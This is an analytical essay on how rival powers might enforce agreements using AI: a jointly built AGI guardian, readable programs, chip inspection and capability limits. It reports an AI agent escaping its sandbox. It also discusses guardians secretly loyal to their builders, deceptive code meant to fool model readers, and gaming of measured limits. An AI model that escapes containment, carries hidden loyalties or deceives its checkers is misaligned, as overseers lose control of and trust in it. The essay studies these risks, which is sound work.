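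A penalty that nobody can switch off will also fall on innocent rulers if the monitors make mistakes. With a 0.1% chance each year of a wrongful conviction, an honest ruler would have a 63% chance of suffering one within a thousand years. The rulers could require a second review before any severe penalty, but a real cheat could use the delay to finish a weapon.

### An AI that guards a constitution

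The most ambitious proposal is a single AI system that the rulers build together and then obey. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can, would make this possible. They think the system could pursue almost any goals its founders chose, for millions and plausibly trillions of years. The first two steps below come from Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, and the rest draw on *AGI and Lock-in*.

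1. The rulers write a constitution and train an AGI to understand it and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. They give the AGI the power to enforce it. Among rulers with armies, this would mean forces stronger than any of theirs.
3. They store exact copies of the AGI in many places, so that damage to one copy can be found and repaired.
4. They restart stored copies from time to time, to check that the systems now in charge still have the original goal.
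5. If a case arises that the constitution doesn't cover, the AGI consults simulations of the founders' minds, should the technology for these exist.

Human institutions come to enforce an agreement differently over time because judges die, their successors reinterpret the text, and soldiers change sides. A stored AGI could give the same ruling in a thousand years as on its first day.

The hardest part would be building the AGI together, because each ruler would fear that another had given it a hidden loyalty and would use it to seize power. The rulers could approve all the data and code in advance, run the same training in separate data centres and compare the results. This would reveal tampering with one of the runs, but not a hidden loyalty that came from the approved data itself. The ruler with the best AI would be the most able to plant such data, and the others might be unable to find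 it. Alternatively, each ruler could build a guardian AI, and any action would need the approval of a majority of the guardians. But if every guardian secretly served its builder, a majority of the rulers could still get any action approved.

Nobody has built an AI that enforces agreements among rulers, and events in 2026 suggest that developers cannot yet do so reliably. In September an AI agent at OpenAI got out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. The company then temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of the thousands of practice environments where it trains its models contributed to recent incidents, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). Even rulers whose AI systems did what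 they wanted would have to prove to their rivals that the AI had no instructions other than to enforce the agreement.

### Agents that can read one another's code

Rulers might not need a common guardian if each could read the rules that the others' AI systems followed. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed this idea in 2004 and called it *program equilibrium*. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) defines it as a set of programs that can read one another, in which no player could do better by changing only their own program.

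Suppose two rulers must each decide whether to honour an arms treaty. The table uses the payoffs from Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other.

| | B honours the treaty | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A honours the treaty | 3 and 3 | 0 and 5 |
| A breaks it | 5 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains by breaking the treaty, and the same is true for B. Both therefore break it and get 1 each.

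Now suppose each ruler hands the decision to a program that can read the other ruler's program. Both rulers submit the same program, which honours the treaty if the other program is identical to it and breaks the treaty otherwise. Both then get 3. If B switches to any other program, A's program will break the treaty and B will get at most 1. The same is true for A, so neither ruler can gain by switching. However, two programs that always break the treaty are also an equilibrium, so letting the programs read each other makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

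Checking for identical code is also fragile, because one extra space in B's program would make both rulers break the treaty. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reviews attempts to do better. Some programs cooperate if they can prove that the other program will too, but this has worked only for programs written in a small language designed for the purpose. In a 2013 tournament that let ordinary programs read each other, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

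Glass considers a kind of simulation more robust. Suppose each ruler's program honours the treaty outright 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until, after about 20 steps on average, one honours the treaty outright. All the earlier ones copy it, so both rulers honour the treaty. A ruler who always broke it would average 1.2 against such a program (5% of 5 plus 95% of 1), instead of the 3 from honouring it.

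Language models can now read such programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when nearly every name in the code was scrambled. Programs that made random choices were harder to judge. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had AI agents write programs for repeated games and read each other's earlier code. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

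An error rate of one in eight would be dangerous in an arms treaty. The test programs were also short, and nobody had designed them to mislead a reader. Newer models are probably more accurate, but rival rulers could use equally capable models to write deceptive code.

Glass tested agreements in plain English instead of code. In each round, one player divides a sum of money after reading the other player's written strategy, and a language model works out what the divider's own strategy requires. Among nine strategies, Mirror, which shares only with players who would share with it, won with a score of about 59. The strategy that always shared came eighth with about 48, and the one that always took everything came last with about 40. Looking untrustworthy by mistake lowered a strategy's score a lot, because losing another player's share did about five times as much harm as giving away a share.

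These results depend on the assumption that each extra dollar is worth less than the last. If the players had valued every dollar equally, the strategy that always took everything would have done slightly better than Mirror, given the same decisions. Readable strategies may therefore help rulers who can be satisfied more than rulers who always want more, unless cheating also leads to a war or destroys something valuable.

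Another difficulty is that advanced AI systems consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. A ruler could put a short, readable program in charge of their forces, but rivals would need to know that the program they read was the one running.

### Checking the computers

Inspectors could look for that proof in the hardware. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips regularly record a fingerprint of the system they were training. The owner would tell inspectors how the training worked, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. Because few factories make advanced chips, inspectors could also track where each chip went. They would only need to check a sample. If 1% of the known chips had done forbidden work, a random check of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the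 time.

Chips the inspectors didn't know about would be harder to deal with, and a secret project might not need many. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in an American executive order that no longer applies, would take about 32,000 chips running for three months. A model trained with a tenth as many operations would need only 3,200. According to 凤凰网, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world.

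Counting operations is also becoming a worse guide to what a system can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws in several countries assumed progress came from training ever larger models, while companies were turning to other methods. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that companies also use computing power to write artificial training data and to have strong models teach weaker ones, and that rules often don't count this computing power. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, still thinks computing power may be the most important resource in AI development. Tracking chips would therefore slow a secret project, though perhaps not stop it.

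Proving compliance can also reveal secrets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because that evidence might have helped other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

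Rulers might avoid this by sending in an AI inspector that could report only "compliant" or "not compliant" and would then erase itself. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and making one they both trusted would raise the same problem as building a guardian together.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic could agree to measure

A recent exchange between two AI companies shows that rivals can struggle to agree even on what to measure. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 23 November 2026 that Jakub Pachocki had proposed shared limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Each limit could loosen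 as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding it.

A perplexity of 10 means that a model's predictions of the next piece of text are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Perplexity equals e^L, where the loss L is the model's average prediction error per piece of text. It describes a model after *pretraining*, in which the model learns from a vast collection of writing, and before *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward it for good results.

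Even honest companies could report figures that are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 2,600 units, but one splits it into 1,300 pieces and the other into 1,000. Their losses per piece are 2.0 and 2.6, and their perplexities are about 7.4 and 13.5. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that training data and methods also affect the scores, and suggests that comparisons within one family of models would be a useful start.

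Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

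Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game. A company could change its training in ways that made the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Finally, he objected that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing AI systems that don't do what people intend. He would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

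Two rulers can share a goal and still sincerely disagree about what to limit, because any single measure favours whoever is strong in the areas it leaves out. If they agreed to limit the size of their AI systems, the one with better training methods would gain an advantage. Limiting how fast each ruler's systems improved on that ruler's earlier ones would avoid difficult comparisons, but would preserve the lead of whoever was ahead.

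The exchange also gives some reason for hope, because each company published figures it would normally keep secret. Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, and Kaplan said he was responding in kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further by giving figures on AI's share of research work and a plan to embed outside evaluators who could check those figures.

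However, the companies have hardly begun to discuss penalties. Constantin observes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Governments could settle these questions for companies, but nobody could do so for rulers. Rulers with superintelligence would also be much better than companies at finding ways around a measure.

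### Disputes, unequal strength and the time before enforcement

Rulers may sign an agreement because its terms are vague. Two rulers might both accept a ban on torture but disagree about whether it covers digital minds, because only one of them thinks digital minds can suffer. The AI enforcing the ban would eventually have to choose one interpretation, and the ruler who lost might decide that someone had corrupted the AI.

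Two honest enforcers can also end up punishing each other. One of Glass's strategies refused to share with anyone who tolerated cheats. Another refused to share with anyone who would take from an unconditionally generous player. The first took from the generous player for tolerating cheats, so the second took from the first. If two rulers' AI systems enforced a treaty in these ways, the systems might come into conflict even though neither ruler had broken it.

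Unequal strength makes it harder for rulers to reach an agreement. A ruler who would probably win a war will demand most of the galaxies, and AI enforcement would make that advantage permanent. A ruler with a temporary lead would want to sign at once, while the others would want to wait until they had caught up. The weaker rulers might also be unable to tell whether the leader's AI systems were honest, even if the leader let them inspect everything.

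The most dangerous time may come just before enforcement begins. A ruler who expects a bad deal has a last chance to attack before the joint guardian becomes too strong, and whoever disarms first is exposed. Handing over forces in small steps could reduce that exposure. Suppose two rulers have 100 units of force each, and each one's chance of winning a war equals their share of the forces the two still hold. If A gave all 100 units to the guardian before B gave any, A's chance would fall from 50% to zero. If they took turns giving ten units, A's first handover would lower A's chance only to 47% before B responded.

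Once each ruler had given the guardian 60 units, the guardian would have 120 and the rulers 80 between them. Until then, no step would shift the odds by more than about six percentage points. In Powell's model of war, a shift that small would not cause a war if fighting would destroy a tenth of everything. But from the start, the guardian would have to defend whichever ruler was attacked, and a secret reserve of weapons would make the arrangement fail.

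### How a binding promise could break up a group of three

The ability to make binding promises can break up a stable group of rulers. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, rulers with powers of 3, 4 and 5 stay together because if two of them removed the third, the stronger of the pair would then remove the weaker. If the stronger could make a binding promise not to do this, the weaker would no longer have that reason to refuse.

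If rulers 3 and 4 could have an AI system bind them never to betray each other, they could safely expel ruler 5. Ruler 3's share would rise permanently from 25% to 43%, and ruler 4's from 33% to 57%. This is an inference from Acemoglu and colleagues' model and not one of their results, because they assume that rulers cannot make such binding promises.

If every pair could make a binding promise at the same time, rulers 3 and 4 would choose each other, because each would get a larger share than with ruler 5. But ruler 3 would also prefer a pact with ruler 5, which would give ruler 3 a 37.5% share, to staying in the group of three. If rulers 3 and 5 got access to a trusted enforcer first, they would expel ruler 4. If all three bound themselves together before any two could, nobody would be expelled.

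Bargaining over the shares would make timing even more important. Ruler 5 could offer ruler 3 half of everything, which is more than the 43% available from ruler 4. Ruler 4 could then offer 55% to ruler 5, and ruler 3 could make a counter-offer to ruler 4. Under any division, two of the three could do better by leaving out the third. The bidding would end only when one pair's promise became binding.

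The same reasoning applies to larger groups of almost equally powerful rulers. The last column covers the case where the smallest possible majority binds itself before anyone else can.

| Rulers at the start | Rulers left without binding promises | Rulers left if a bare majority binds itself first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 25 | 15 | 13 |

Binding promises would at least stop the survivors from expelling one another later. But rulers who expected to be left out might attack before the others could make them. To prevent this, the whole group could agree that no AI system would enforce a pact unless every ruler had signed it. That rule would also have to be enforced before any smaller group found another way to bind its members.

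### The cost of an agreement nobody can break

Protecting an agreement from betrayal also makes its mistakes harder to correct. If a majority of rulers could amend the agreement, they could use that power to expel another ruler. If every ruler had to consent to an amendment, most mistakes would remain. For example, if each of five rulers independently had a 60% chance of recognising a mistake, a majority would recognise it 68% of the time, but all five would do so only 8% of the time.

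A ruler who benefited from a mistake in the agreement would have no reason to correct it. For example, an agreement might let each ruler treat the digital minds they create however they like. If four of five rulers later learned that these minds were suffering, the AI enforcing the agreement would still protect the fifth's right to keep creating and mistreating them. Rulers whose values improved over the centuries would also have to keep their earlier promises.

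The rulers could limit the damage by binding themselves on only a few matters, such as attacks and torture, and leaving the rest open. They could also give the agreement an end date, but each would then have a reason to prepare for war as that date approached. An agreement enforced for a century while they reflected would settle less of the future than dividing the galaxies forever, but it would depend on the same rulers being able to agree again.

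Everyone except the rulers would be excluded from the agreement. Past settlements among the powerful seldom lasted, because the people they excluded could strike, rebel or outlive those who made them. An AI guardian that enforced the rulers' ownership of the galaxies would treat any later claim by other people, or by minds the rulers created, as an attempt to take someone's property. A ruler who came to sympathise with the excluded could share only the galaxies he or she owned.
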